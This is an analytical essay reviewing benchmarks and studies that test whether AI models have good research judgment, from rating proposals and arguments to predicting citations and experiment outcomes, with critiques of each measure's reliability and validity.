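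At least one of the models' weaknesses had little to do with judging research. In 18 of the 92 pairs, both proposals answered the same question. The guidance given to both raters and models said to judge the ideas themselves, not how well the proposals answered the question. Yet 42 percent of the models' explanations on these pairs rested mainly on how well the proposals answered it, compared with 5 percent on the other pairs. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, five leading models gained an average of 17 points on the 18 pairs and nothing on the other 74.

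A gain of 17 points on 18 pairs is only about three more correct answers per model, so its true size is uncertain. The models also remained below the experts. Fable 5 rose from 31 to 47 percent on these pairs, while other raters matched the key on 82 percent. But on the 74 pairs from different questions, Fable 5 scored 69 percent with the questions visible, not far below the experts' 76.

### Rating arguments instead of projects

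Experts may find it easier to agree about something narrower than a whole project. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) introduces LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation), a collection of texts that defend a position, mostly in philosophy, decision theory and AI safety, along with critiques of each text. Nobody can look up the right conclusion in these subjects, but people who disagree about free will can still agree that a particular objection doesn't address the argument it criticizes. The researchers therefore rated the critiques rather than the conclusions.

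One text in the dataset claims to derive a moral conclusion from facts alone. It argues that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie ought to marry Madeline, and that all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, so Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One critique objects that the first premise already contains an "ought." This objection is poor because the premise only reports what someone believes. Three raters gave the objection between 0 and 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, and gave at least 0.95 to a critique that found the hidden moral claim in the second premise. Claude Opus 4 gave the poor objection 0.9.

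To test reliability, four to six people rated critiques from a set of 52 and then spent seven or eight hours discussing them. Many of the large disagreements came from different readings of a text, and discussion resolved nearly all of them. The raters came to agree closely on the strength of one critique while still disagreeing about its conclusion. On a combined measure of error, the raters' first ratings differed from the final average by 0.08 to 0.13, while GPT-5, the best model at the time, differed by 0.17. This comparison slightly favors the raters because the average included their own final scores.

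*Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reports that LMCA had grown to 1,461 arguments by August 2026. One researcher, Emery Cooper, had rated all but 16 of them. Epoch AI explains that a model's score is 100 times the correlation between its overall ratings and the experts' average. Cooper and colleagues estimate that a perfect judge would score only about 85, because the experts' ratings are noisy.

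Relying mainly on one rater can make a key more consistent, but her individual errors don't average out. By 2025, three colleagues had each rated more than 100 of the same critiques, which provides some check on those errors. Cooper and colleagues also suspected that a model could score well just by recognizing patterns in style, because models wrote a disproportionate share of the weak critiques in the 2025 version, and the long critiques that the researchers wrote themselves were almost always strong.

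The Conceptual Reasoning Index combines LMCA, which counts for 60 percent, with two other tests that count for 20 percent each. One checks whether a model's stated probabilities and preferences are logically consistent, and the other consists of multiple-choice questions on decision theory. With ceilings of 85 for LMCA and 100 for the others, the highest possible index score is about 91. Claude Opus 5 led in August 2026 with 73.6, give or take 2.1. The remaining 17 points are its distance from a perfect judge, so they don't measure how far it is from human experts. However, Cooper and colleagues report that on LMCA, experts agree with each other more closely than models agree with them.

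### One model, two very different results

Opus 5 led the index but scored 51 percent on *TASTE*, no better than guessing. If both tests measure research judgment, this suggests poor convergent validity.

One explanation is that the two tasks measure different skills. Judging whether an objection defeats an argument mostly requires careful reasoning about the text, while ranking research projects also requires a sense of what matters and what is likely to work. A good critic of arguments could be poor at choosing problems, as many people are.

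But *TASTE* is too small to show that the two skills are distinct. The 19 models averaged 52 percent, with a standard deviation of about 5 points. If they all had equally good judgment and made their errors independently, chance alone would produce about that much spread on 92 pairs. A ranking this noisy can't be expected to match any other. Haiku 4.5, a small model from October 2025, finished 5 points above Opus 5, but dropped from 56 to 40 percent when the team removed the four proposals that appear most often.

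Opus 5's score also changed with the wording of the task. For the main results, Baig and colleagues asked each model to predict how a particular researcher had scored the proposals. When they asked for the model's own opinion instead, Opus 5 got 62 percent and overtook Fable 5, which stayed at 60 percent. When they asked for a prediction but replaced the written guidance with examples of past ratings, Opus 5 got 35 percent. Its place on the index is therefore weak evidence for or against convergent validity, because Opus 5 has no stable *TASTE* score to compare it with.

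In both tests, experts matched other experts better than models did. This is some evidence of a real lag in judgment, but it would be stronger if the tests came from unrelated fields. Both relied on people who work on AI risk, who may share preferences.

Models can also learn to predict expert ratings. Bao and colleagues found that three existing models predicted scientists' ratings poorly, with correlations no higher than 0.35. They then trained a small open model on part of the ratings. In new pairs of hypotheses, its versions for biology and social science picked the one a scientist had rated higher 62 to 69 percent of the time. The best existing models for predicting human preferences performed close to chance. Reviewers at 46 conferences agreed on which of two papers was better 61 percent of the time, although comparing papers is a different task. As with the model that Gong and colleagues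 trained on publication records, the score doesn't show whether the small model gained better judgment or only learned what scientists tend to like.

### Good designs, weaker questions

In November 2026, Hall and Myers applied the approach to political science in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* They wanted a test in a messier field than AI research, at a time when METR was also starting to test how well models rate philosophical arguments. Their benchmark, SnyderBench, is named after James Snyder, a leading scholar of American politics and one of Hall's former advisors. Unlike *TASTE*, it has separate results for problem choice and for study design, which is part of experimental taste.

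Hall and Myers gave summaries of 22 of Snyder's papers, as examples of good taste, to 19 OpenAI and Anthropic models ranging from GPT-3.5 to Claude Fable 5.2. They asked each model 15 times to propose a study of cause and effect in American politics, which produced more than 260 usable proposals. Graders then compared a model's proposal with a condensed version of a highly cited Snyder paper, without knowing which was which. Some graders were language models and others were PhD candidates in American politics who didn't know Snyder's work well. They judged which design would answer its own question more convincingly, and which study would teach more about an important question if nobody yet knew the answers.

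GPT-4's designs beat Snyder's only 9 percent of the time. From January 2026 onward, almost all the leading models from the two companies won on design. Earlier models had often proposed comparing states that adopted a policy with states that didn't, while the newer ones looked for natural experiments, in which events outside the researcher's control create comparable groups. But even recent models mostly lost on the value of the question. The human graders also did not consistently agree about which questions were better.

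Hall and Myers suggest that the models may not yet have learned what makes a question in political science important, which would be a real lag in problem choice. Or the quality of a question may not be a meaningful concept in a field like this, which would leave the models no standard to meet. They also suggest that people may value a question partly because a human came up with it. The blind comparison is evidence against this last idea, unless the graders could guess which questions humans had written.

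One question can be better than another even when graders agree little more often than chance. Suppose Snyder's question is better in every pair and each grader notices this 65 percent of the time. Two graders will then agree on only 54.5 percent of pairs, which is hard to tell from chance in a small study, yet Snyder will win almost two-thirds of the comparisons. If the graders were choosing at random, the models would win about half. Their losses suggest that the graders were responding to a shared criterion, which could be importance or a liking for the kind of question their field already rewards.

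Some of the contrast between designs and questions may come from the human baseline. Snyder's papers were highly cited, so other political scientists had already found their questions interesting, while the models' questions had not been screened in this way. The papers' designs were easier to beat because many are decades old, and a model can use better methods for studying cause and effect that became common only later.

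Having a second panel grade the same pairs would help separate the two readings. If both panels preferred the same questions, political scientists would have a common standard that the models fail to meet, though it might still be a poor one. If the two panels' results were unrelated, it would be hard to say what standard the models were failing to meet.

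## Do ratings given before the work predict how the work turns out?

Even when experts agree on which research proposals are good, their ratings have predictive validity only if the proposals they rate higher turn out better. Checking this takes a lot of work, because somebody has to do the research, including the projects that looked unpromising. A group at Stanford did this in two linked studies.

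### Reviewers preferred the AI's ideas

In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) asked 49 researchers in natural language processing to write one idea each. Every idea had to be about prompting, which means instructing a language model in ways that improve its performance, because such projects need little computing power. An AI agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote ideas on the same topics. It generated 4,000 rough ideas per topic, only about 200 of them distinct, and ranked the distinct ones by comparing them in pairs. The study used two sets of 49 AI ideas, one taken from the agent's top-ranked ideas and one that the first author chose by hand from the agent's output. Seventeen ideas were in both sets. A language model rewrote all the human and AI ideas in one style, and 79 reviewers wrote 298 reviews without knowing where each idea came from.

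On a scale of 1 to 10, the AI's top-ranked ideas averaged 5.64 for novelty, against 4.84 for the human ideas. The hand-picked AI ideas averaged 5.81. Reviewers also found the AI's ideas somewhat more exciting and slightly less feasible, and expected them to work about as well as the human ones.

The 49 human writers did not submit their best ideas. Thirty-seven thought of theirs on the spot, and on average the writers placed their idea in the top 43 percent of those they had worked on. The AI's ideas, however, had been ranked highest among many candidates.

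The reviewers did not agree much. When Si and colleagues split them in half and used one half's scores to pick out the top and bottom quarter of ideas, the other half agreed 56.1 percent of the time, where chance would give 50. By the same measure, reviewers at NeurIPS 2021, a machine-learning conference, agreed 66 percent of the time, but they read finished papers. The overall score correlated strongly with excitement (0.85) and novelty (0.73) but barely with feasibility (0.10), so ideas lost almost no marks for being hard to carry out.

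### What happened when people carried the ideas out

In the follow-up, *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited 43 researchers and randomly assigned each of them one idea within a preferred topic. Nineteen got a human idea and 24 got an AI idea, without being told which. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours each on the experiments and wrote them up in four-page papers. They could change details such as the dataset, but not the central method. Then 58 reviewers, again blind to the source, wrote 181 reviews of the papers and their code.

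| Average score (1–10) | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Scores for the AI's ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on all four measures. Before the work, reviewers expected the AI's ideas to be more effective by 1.17 points, but afterward those ideas scored 0.66 points lower on effectiveness than the human ones. The AI's lead at the proposal stage had disappeared, but with only 43 projects, its final deficit could be due to chance, so the study doesn't show that the human ideas were better.

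Reviewers' comments suggest why. Before the work, many judged an idea assuming it would succeed; one wrote, "Assuming the experiments are successful and thorough, it would be a solid paper." Afterward, almost all reviewers considered the results, and they also noticed missing comparisons and heavy computing requirements. Some AI ideas had called for more work than anyone could finish in three months. One proposed having native speakers of several languages rate a model's output, which a reviewer had called a potential major contribution. The researcher who carried it out used a language model as the judge instead, and a later reviewer marked the paper down for that. Researchers dropped a planned human evaluation in this way from six of the 24 AI ideas, but the AI ideas' scores still fell significantly further when Si and colleagues excluded those six.

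Part of the fall was probably due to chance in which ideas were chosen. The 24 AI ideas that people carried out had an average predicted effectiveness of 6.00, while the full sets of AI ideas averaged about 5.5. The 19 human ideas averaged 4.83, against 5.10 for all 49. If the unusually high and low ratings were errors, new reviewers would not repeat them, so the AI scores would drop and the human scores would rise even if reviewers learned nothing from the experiments. This could account for about 0.75 points of the 1.83-point difference between the two changes in effectiveness, leaving more than a point unexplained.

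A stricter test compares ideas from the same source to see whether the higher-rated ones did better. Si and colleagues found correlations between scores before and after the work that ranged from −0.32 (excitement, AI ideas) to 0.21 (excitement, human ideas). For the overall score, they were −0.09 for AI ideas and 0.16 for human ideas. None of these correlations differs reliably from zero. But with so few projects, a correlation had to exceed roughly 0.4 to be statistically reliable, so a modest link could have gone undetected.

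Noise in the reviews also makes such a link harder to detect. The expected observed correlation is the true correlation multiplied by √(*r*₁*r*₂), where *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the reliabilities of the scores given before and after the work. If both were 0.5, even perfect foresight would produce an expected correlation of only 0.5. The data therefore give no evidence that reviewers could pick the better ideas, but they don't rule out that ability.

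The outcome in this study is another set of expert opinions. Reviewers of the finished papers had much more information, but they came from a similar population to the earlier raters and may have shared their preferences about what is novel or exciting. Effectiveness is the closest to a factual measure, since the review form asked whether the method beat established alternatives. The results also cover only prompting research and a model from June 2024.

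Still, the AI looked better here when scored by expert ratings than by outcomes. This counts against the idea that AI judgment appears to lag because expert ratings always make it look worse than it is.

### Can experts tell which method will win?

Reviewers aren't needed if the question is only which of two methods scores higher on standard tests. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) took pairs of methods from published papers, such as two ways of tricking a model into ignoring its safety rules. The winner was the method that did better on most of the paper's benchmarks. The researchers had 25 experts judge 45 pairs from natural language processing based on descriptions, with five experts assigned to each pair.

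By majority vote, the five picked the winner on 22 of 45 pairs (48.9 percent). The margin of error is about 15 points either way, so they may still have modest skill. Errors in the answer key can't explain the result, because the last round of checks on the full collection of pairs found that only 2.5 percent of labels were wrong.

Two other figures from the study are less favorable to the experts than they look. Taking only the most accurate expert on each topic raises the score to 60 percent, but Wen and colleagues chose those experts by their results on the same pairs. If all five experts on every topic had tossed coins, the top scorers would have averaged about 69 percent. Individual experts also agreed with the majority 75.1 percent of the time, but each expert's own vote counts toward the majority, and five people tossing coins would agree with their majority 69 percent of the time.

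This test is narrow and difficult. The experts spent only about nine minutes on each pair, and the pairs came from an especially hard part of the collection. Ideas that fail completely rarely lead to published papers, so the experts had little chance to show that they could spot hopeless ones. They also weren't asked which project was more worth doing. Still, the result is a reason for caution about *TASTE*, in which experts matched one another's preferences on 77 percent of the final pairs, because that agreement doesn't measure how often the preferred project would have succeeded.

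### Newer models predicting their own experiments

Models have improved greatly since the Stanford studies, and Kanke tested six recent ones in October 2026, including Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra. Each model read seven recent papers and proposed five small experiments per paper, once alone and once as a team of copies. For every experiment, the model set a threshold and estimated the probability that the result would pass it. It also ranked each set of five by how worthwhile the experiments were. Other AI agents then attempted all 415 experiments, including those ranked last.

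The models' forecasts had some predictive value. Kanke scored them by the average squared gap between the stated probability and the result, counting a pass as 1 and a failure as 0, so lower is better. The models scored 0.192, while forecasting the average pass rate every time would have scored 0.240. A fresh copy of the same model that saw only the original paper and the written plans did about as well, so designing the experiment gave a model no measurable advantage in predicting its result.

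The rankings were less impressive, because the experiment the model ranked first was the most valuable only about as often as the one it wrote down first. Three AI auditors looked at the results and decided which of the five experiments had been most valuable. The model had ranked that experiment first in 38 percent of cases, compared with the 20 percent expected from a random pick. Models tended to write the obvious experiments first and rank them highly, and an obvious experiment is more likely to work as planned.

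AI systems supplied all the ratings, so these figures can't be compared with those from the Stanford studies. They do show that current models' judgments before the work have some power to predict how it turns out. We don't know how well experts would predict the results of the same 415 experiments.

### Spotting a flawed plan

Predicting success may be too much to ask of anyone. A more modest skill is noticing that an experiment can't answer the question it was designed for, for example because it lacks a proper comparison or because the test data have leaked into the training data. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is a test of this skill built from papers submitted to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference.

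The answer key comes from the conference's own reviewers, who score each paper's soundness separately from its novelty or overall merit. From 35,209 submissions, the team kept papers whose reviewers were fairly confident and agreed closely. It classed papers with an average soundness score of 3 or more out of 4 as high and those with 2 or less as low, and dropped the rest. A language model then extracted each paper's hypothesis and experimental plan, without the results. This produced 1,099 proposals, 641 of high soundness and 458 of low.

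When asked for a straightforward assessment, 12 AI models approved an average of 74 percent of the low-soundness proposals and 92 percent of the high-soundness ones. When told to reject anything not clearly strong, they approved only 20 percent of the low-soundness proposals, but only 36 percent of the high-soundness ones. GPT-5.4 approved none at all under these instructions.

The stricter instructions changed the models' leniency much more than their ability to tell good proposals from bad. The average of the share of good proposals accepted and the share of bad ones rejected was 59 percent under the neutral instructions and 58 percent under the strict ones, where chance is 50 percent. The 74 percent figure alone is therefore a weak measure of poor taste, because it mostly reflects a tendency to accept proposals, which one sentence in the instructions can reverse.

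The key has a weakness too. The conference reviewers had read the whole paper, so they may have marked it as unsound for something the plan didn't reveal, such as sloppy execution of a good plan. To check this, Ho and colleagues had 12 machine-learning researchers judge 327 of the proposals from the plan alone. The models still approved 65 percent of the proposals these experts judged unsound, which is good evidence that the models were too lenient by these experts' standards. However, only one expert judged each proposal, so we can't tell how often a second expert would have agreed with the models instead. Nobody carried out the rejected plans either, so the test compares AI judgment with expert opinion before and after the work, not with what a better plan would have found.

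### Choices at past decision points

Another approach is to cut off the record of a real project at a decision point and ask for the next step. The rest of the record then offers some evidence about which choice was good.

Anthropic compared models with its own researchers at moments when a researcher had gone on a detour. The judge was a copy of Claude that knew how each session had ended, while the models saw only the work up to the detour. The sessions date from January to March 2026 and were open-ended investigations, such as finding out why a training run kept crashing. Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, won 51 percent of the comparisons, and Mythos Preview, from April 2026, won 64 percent.

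Selecting moments when the researcher took a detour gives the model a large advantage. Suppose a researcher and a model are equally good, each choosing well at 80 percent of moments, and their mistakes are unrelated. The model will still choose well at 80 percent of the moments selected because the researcher chose badly, so it will look far superior. If the moments are instead selected because the researcher chose well, the model can at best match the researcher.

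This is why the models' win rate of about 20 percent at moments where the researcher's choice was already strong matters. If that rate applies to Mythos Preview and the two sets together represent all the decisions in a session, detours would have to make up over two-thirds of the comparisons for the model to win more than half overall. That seems unlikely for experienced researchers.

Hindsight also makes the comparison uneven, because the judge could see that the researcher's choice had led to a detour but had to predict the result of the model's suggestion, which nobody had tried. The judge was also a Claude model and may have favored suggestions that resembled its own, although the second set shows that it didn't favor the models automatically. The rise from 51 to 64 percent is a more useful finding because both models were tested on the same moments. Each figure has a margin of error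 of 8 or 9 points.

In *The Tasteful Agent*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026) used recorded results instead of imagined ones. They collected 502 decision points from AI agents' work, 390 in software engineering and 112 in machine-learning research. At some of these points, two attempts at the same task had gone in different directions, and only one had succeeded. At others, an agent had given up on one approach and succeeded with another. The model being tested saw the work up to that point and chose between the two directions.

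Each question came up twice, with the options in opposite orders, and a model got credit only if it was right both times. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 59.7 percent. Pan and colleagues compare this with 25 percent for random guessing, which overstates the model's judgment because it chose the same option in both orders on 89 percent of questions. A model that always did so without any judgment would score 50 percent. When each answer is counted separately, GPT-5.6 Sol was right about 65 percent of the time.

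The team made the test harder by removing questions that four AI models could all answer correctly from the wording of the two options, without seeing the project. This prevents easy points, but it keeps every question where the option that sounds better is the wrong one. For one type of engineering question, the four models were right 76 to 86 percent of the time from the wording alone before the removal, and 35 to 64 percent of the time on the questions that remained. A low score is therefore weak evidence of how well models would choose in ordinary work.

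Comparisons within the test are more informative. Twelve of the 14 models did better on the research questions than on the engineering ones, the opposite of what we would expect if research judgment developed last. But older agents, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, made the mistakes in the research questions, while GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 made those in the engineering questions. The models may have done better on the research questions because newer models can spot an older model's errors more easily.

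The models averaged 62 percent when the project record already contained a decisive fact, but only 21 percent when the answer could be learned only through further work. Giving two of the models more time to reason made no measurable difference. People would presumably also find the second kind of question harder, so the drop isn't evidence that AI is behind them. Two human reviewers chose a direction on 100 questions before they saw the outcomes, but Pan and colleagues report only the preferences the reviewers gave afterward, which matched the key 98.8 percent of the time. Those preferences confirm the key, but they aren't a human baseline because the reviewers had hindsight, which the experts in *TasteVal* did not.

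## What do citations and later publications say about judgment?

Si and colleagues needed 43 researchers and more than 4,000 hours of work to learn how 43 research ideas turned out. Citation counts can be used to assess millions of ideas with almost no extra work, because databases already collect them and test makers don't have to recruit experts. They also reflect the judgment of a whole field instead of a few raters. A citation is some evidence that an idea was useful, because whoever cited the paper had a reason to mention it. But researchers cite papers for many reasons, and only some of them concern the quality of the idea.

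### What else moves a citation count

Thelwall, Kousha and colleagues (2022), in *In which fields are citations indicators of research quality?*, compared the citations of 87,739 journal articles with grades from the UK's national research assessment, where more than 1,000 experts grade universities' research from one to four stars for originality, significance and rigor. The team adjusted each article's citations for its field and year. Articles with more citations tended to have better grades in all 34 subject areas, but the correlation ranged from 0.02 to 0.57, with chemistry the highest. Mathematics had a correlation of 0.35, and the arts and humanities generally had the lowest correlations.

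If grades and adjusted citations both follow bell curves, a correlation of 0.57 means that the more-cited of two randomly chosen articles is also the one experts consider better about 70 percent of the time. At a correlation of 0.35, this falls to 62 percent. These figures estimate the noise ceilings for a test of taste scored by citations. The real ceilings may be higher, because the experts made errors too (each had about 370 pieces of work to grade in a year), or lower, because some panels could consult citation data when two experts disagreed. Very high citation counts don't guarantee quality either, since every subject had at least one article among its 25 most cited that did not earn four stars.

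*Is Peer-Reviewing Worth the Effort?* (2024) lists other influences on citations, including the venue, the topic, and the authors' number, reputation and affiliation. It adds that the most-cited papers are often datasets, benchmarks, tools and surveys, which help others make progress, and that the most-cited paper is "rarely the first, last or best." A literature review in *A two-stage model for factors influencing citation counts* (2025) finds that the journal's average citation rate is often the most reliable indicator of a paper's citations, and that larger teams have an advantage. *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science* (2021) reports that when a field publishes very many papers a year, citations go disproportionately to papers that already have many, and new papers rarely become highly cited.

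A description of an idea reveals little about how famous its authors are or which journal will print it. For a judge who sees only the description, these influences act much like random errors in the answer key. But the description does reveal whether the topic is popular, so a judge can score well by picking fashionable topics, without any sense of what is worth doing.

### Predicting which papers take off

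*TastyBench* uses citation velocity, the rate at which a paper gains citations, because this measure was expected to favor work that other researchers could quickly put to use. It fits a straight line, citations(*t*) = *a* + *bt*, to a paper's total citations at each month, and the slope *b* is the velocity. A paper with 30 citations after five months and 90 after fifteen has a velocity of 6 per month.

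They began with 200 papers on reinforcement learning for language models, all published between January and March 2024 and cited at least 20 times. They kept only the 38 that presented new algorithms for mathematics, coding and reasoning, and ranked these by velocity over the first 15 months. A language model condensed each abstract into a paragraph on the core idea, without results. A second model then chose between these paragraphs in pairs. Its choices produced a ranking of all 38 papers, and its score was the correlation between that ranking and the one by velocity.

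The developers worded the question in three ways. They asked which project a researcher should pursue, which project a researcher who cared only about citation velocity should pursue, and which paper had gained citations faster. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, leading models of late 2025, did about equally badly with all three wordings, so they weren't failing merely because they valued something other than citations. For 25 papers, the developers also tried summaries of 300 to 400 words, which helped little.

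They concluded that leading models did not have superhuman research taste, but declined to say the models were worse than people. For comparison, they gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the full introduction and methods section of each paper. It scored 0.525, which they treated as a rough lower bound for superhuman ability.

That conclusion doesn't follow from the results. Introductions often discuss how the experiments went, so the 0.525 shows that a paper's success is partly predictable from text written after the work, but not how well anyone could predict it from a paragraph without results. No experts took the test, and their level could be close to zero, since conference reviewers' scores barely predict the later citations of the papers they accept. If the best experts would score 0.05, a model with 0.15 would be superhuman. With only 38 papers, chance alone can also move a correlation near zero by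 about 0.3 in either direction.

The developers cautioned that velocity may reflect a team's computing power or prestige. They also noted that the test can't show whether a model recognizes an idea that won't work, because every paper in the set was a published success. Of the other measures they compared with velocity, total citations probably had the closest correlation. That is expected, because a paper's average monthly gain in citations over 15 months is nearly its total divided by 15. Velocity therefore has most of the weaknesses of a plain citation count.

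### A judge trained on 720,000 pairs

Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, used the same kind of signal on a far larger scale, and for training as well as testing. From 2.1 million papers published through 2024, they built 720,341 pairs, 83 percent of them in physics. The papers in each pair came from the same subfield and about the same time. One had at least 8 more citations than the other, and the difference was at least 30 percent of the more-cited paper's total. A model read both titles, abstracts and dates, reasoned about them and picked the paper it predicted had more citations. Training adjusted the model to increase its reward, which was 1 for a correct pick and 0 for a wrong one.

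The test used 1,000 new pairs with wider gaps. The two citation counts in each pair differed by at least 32 and by at least half of the larger count. The model judged each pair twice, in opposite orders, and had to be right both times.

| Model | Correct in both orders |
|---|---|
| Trained judge (30 billion parameters) | 82.7% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 81.6% |
| MiniMax-M3 Thinking | 78.5% |
| GLM-5.1 Thinking | 76.4% |
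| The judge before training | 69.7% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 Thinking | 68.7% |

The judge's lead of 1.1 points over GPT-5.4 is within the margin of error, and GPT-5.4 was ahead in computer science, by 87.5 to 83.5 percent. So a general model predicted citations about as well as one trained only for that task. However, GPT-5.4 may have memorized which papers became famous. The trained judge could not have done this for papers that came out after its base model, and it still got 81.4 percent on 194 pairs from September to December 2025. The team collected the citation counts less than 11 months after those papers came out, so this score is evidence that the judge can predict early attention, but it doesn't show whether the judge can predict lasting importance.

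These scores look much better than the ones from *TastyBench*, but the task is easier. The papers in each pair differ widely in citations, while *TastyBench* ranks fairly successful papers on one narrow subject. More importantly, the judge reads the whole abstract, and abstracts usually report results. Recognizing success in a description of finished work is a different skill from choosing a project before anyone has tried it.

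### What has the judge learned?

Tong and colleagues checked for several shortcuts the judge might have used. Because famous authors attract citations, the team collected 541 pairs in which both papers were linked to the same computer science professor and came from the same quarter and subfield. In another 245 pairs, the papers had very similar topics, as measured by software that compares the meaning of texts. Training improved the two main models' scores by 8 to 12 points on these sets, so the gains don't depend only on guessing who wrote a paper or picking the more popular topic.

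Some shortcuts remain. A professor may write one paper with a student and another with a team at a large company, and the two may appear in very different journals or only one may come with popular software. Part of the improvement may also have nothing to do with science. Before training, the smallest model scored 5 percent, far below the 25 percent expected from random guessing in each order, presumably because it tended to choose the paper in the same position whichever way the pair was ordered. Training removed much of this bias. The larger models had less of it to begin with, but its reduction could also explain some of their gain, including on the control sets.

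The judge improved on two other measures of success. It picked the paper with better conference reviews 88.5 percent of the time, up from 76.8, and the paper with more online attention 86.3 percent of the time, up from 78.1. Tong and colleagues take this as a sign that it learned something general about scientific value. But the review test was easy, because nearly all of its pairs compared a submission from the top tenth of ratings with one from the bottom tenth. And the improvement at predicting attention from news sites and social media could equally mean that the judge learned what gets noticed.

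Its scores by field suggest that it learned something besides quality. It did better in mathematics (89.7 percent) than in physics (81.2 percent), although citations track expert opinion more closely in physics, according to Thelwall and colleagues. This is weak evidence, because mathematics papers collect few citations, so a gap of 32 citations is more extreme there and may be easier to predict. A better test would use pairs in which experts prefer the paper with fewer citations. A judge that had learned quality would pick the experts' choice more often than one that had learned popularity.

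Tong and colleagues then used a small version of the judge to train a model that proposes follow-up studies. Three leading models predicted which title and abstract would attract more citations, and they chose the trained model's ideas over the untrained version's in about four comparisons out of five. But nobody carried out any of the ideas, and in the study by Si and colleagues, AI ideas lost their lead when they were carried out.

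### Comparing proposals with next year's papers

*Proof of Time* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2026) asks models to predict later citations and awards from evidence available up to a cutoff date, then scores the predictions once the outcomes are known. This tests the models on outcomes they have not read about in training. The paper calls both citations and awards imperfect proxies for the quality of an idea.

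Zhong and colleagues applied the same principle to writing proposals instead of judging them. For *IdeaTaste*, they had AI agents search only the literature available by the end of 2025 in four areas: machine learning systems, code generation, automated research, and world models (AI models that predict how an environment will change). The agents wrote more than 90,000 proposals, which Zhong and colleagues compared with 11,566 papers that researchers published between January and August 2026.

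Two methods measure how well the proposals match the papers. Citation matching pairs each proposal with the paper whose reference list overlaps most with its own, and each paper with its closest proposal. For idea matching, a language model summarizes every document under five headings: type of contribution, problem, motivation, approach and research plan. Another model then checks each paper against the five most similar proposals. The score is the share of the papers' headings that at least one of these proposals matches, with more weight on headings where papers rarely match each other.

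Zhong and colleagues scored the 2026 papers against one another in the same way and call the result the human level. It is only 16 to 21 percent for citations and 11 to 14 percent for ideas, because researchers in one field mostly work on different things. The AI agents reached about 26 percent of the human level on citations and 18 percent on ideas. A standard run has 300 proposals, far fewer than the number of human papers, but the agents' scores rose only slightly when the team generated as many proposals as there were papers.

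Read as a measure of taste, this is one of the largest lags that anyone has reported. The six models were mostly small or inexpensive ones, so it says little about the strongest systems. There is also a problem with the measure itself. Eleven reviewers rated a sample of 96 proposals and 96 papers from 2026 without knowing which was which, and the models that matched the human papers best got the worst ratings:

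| | Idea matching (%) | Reviewers' overall rating (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| Papers from 2026 | 12.3 | 49.5 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 4.2 | 22.5 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 2.6 | 35.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.4 | 39.4 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 1.9 | 44.4 |
| K2 Horizon | 1.5 | 42.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 1.3 | 46.9 |

The matching scores in the table are averages over the four areas, from runs in which agents could read one another's earlier proposals. Reviewers saw only 16 proposals from each model, so the order of the lower five could be partly due to chance. But Llama 4 Scout is far behind on ratings and well ahead on matching. It is also the oldest of the six, released in April 2025. If matching measured taste, the taste of AI systems would have declined while their other research skills improved rapidly. The two measures rank the models in nearly opposite order, which is a clear failure of convergent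 validity.

### The better idea that nobody pursued

Matching rewards similarity to a published paper, as one pair of documents from the study shows. Some language models consist of many specialized parts, called experts, and use only a few at a time. Fetching an expert that isn't already in fast memory slows the model down. A 2026 paper addressed this by retraining the component that selects experts so that it would favor recently used ones. One AI proposal was to leave the model unchanged and try to predict which experts would be needed next, so that the system could load them in advance. The proposal matched the paper on problem and motivation but not on approach or plan. Nobody compared the two solutions, so the proposal would get the same score even if its solution were better.

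The loss is greater when nobody in the field worked on the problem. Suppose fifty teams spend 2026 refining a popular technique, and an agent proposes a method that would make the technique unnecessary. If no team had the same idea, the proposal matches nothing in the human papers and adds nothing to the idea score. It also takes one of the run's 300 places, which the agent could have used for another refinement that would probably have matched. If the technique later turns out to be a dead end, the agents that recommended it keep their scores.

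A reader of *TastyBench* had suggested a test much like this one. Its developers found the idea interesting but saw a weakness in "assuming real-life trends provide the best ground truth." Zhong and colleagues accept that matching doesn't measure quality, and they used the reviewers to check whether unmatched proposals were overlooked opportunities. They concluded that these proposals were weaker. Reviewers rated the expected success of unmatched proposals at 47 out of 100, compared with 54 for matched proposals and about 71 for the human papers.

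The evidence for that conclusion is weak. Unmatched proposals received overall ratings only about one point lower than matched ones. The comparison with human papers is uneven because reviewers read abstracts, and a finished paper's abstract usually reports that the method worked, while a proposal has no results yet. Reviewers also judged 86 percent of the proposals to be AI work, so many of their ratings were not truly blind. And an average over 48 unmatched proposals can't rule out that one or two were excellent, which is what matters most in a search for overlooked ideas.

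AI proposals match human papers far more often on problems than on approaches. But human papers also match one another more often on problems (19 to 28 percent) than on approaches (4 to 7 percent), because an approach is more specific. Relative to these human rates, Llama 4 Scout did about equally well under every heading, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash did worst on research plans. The higher match rate on problems is therefore weak evidence that AI is better at problem choice than at experimental taste.

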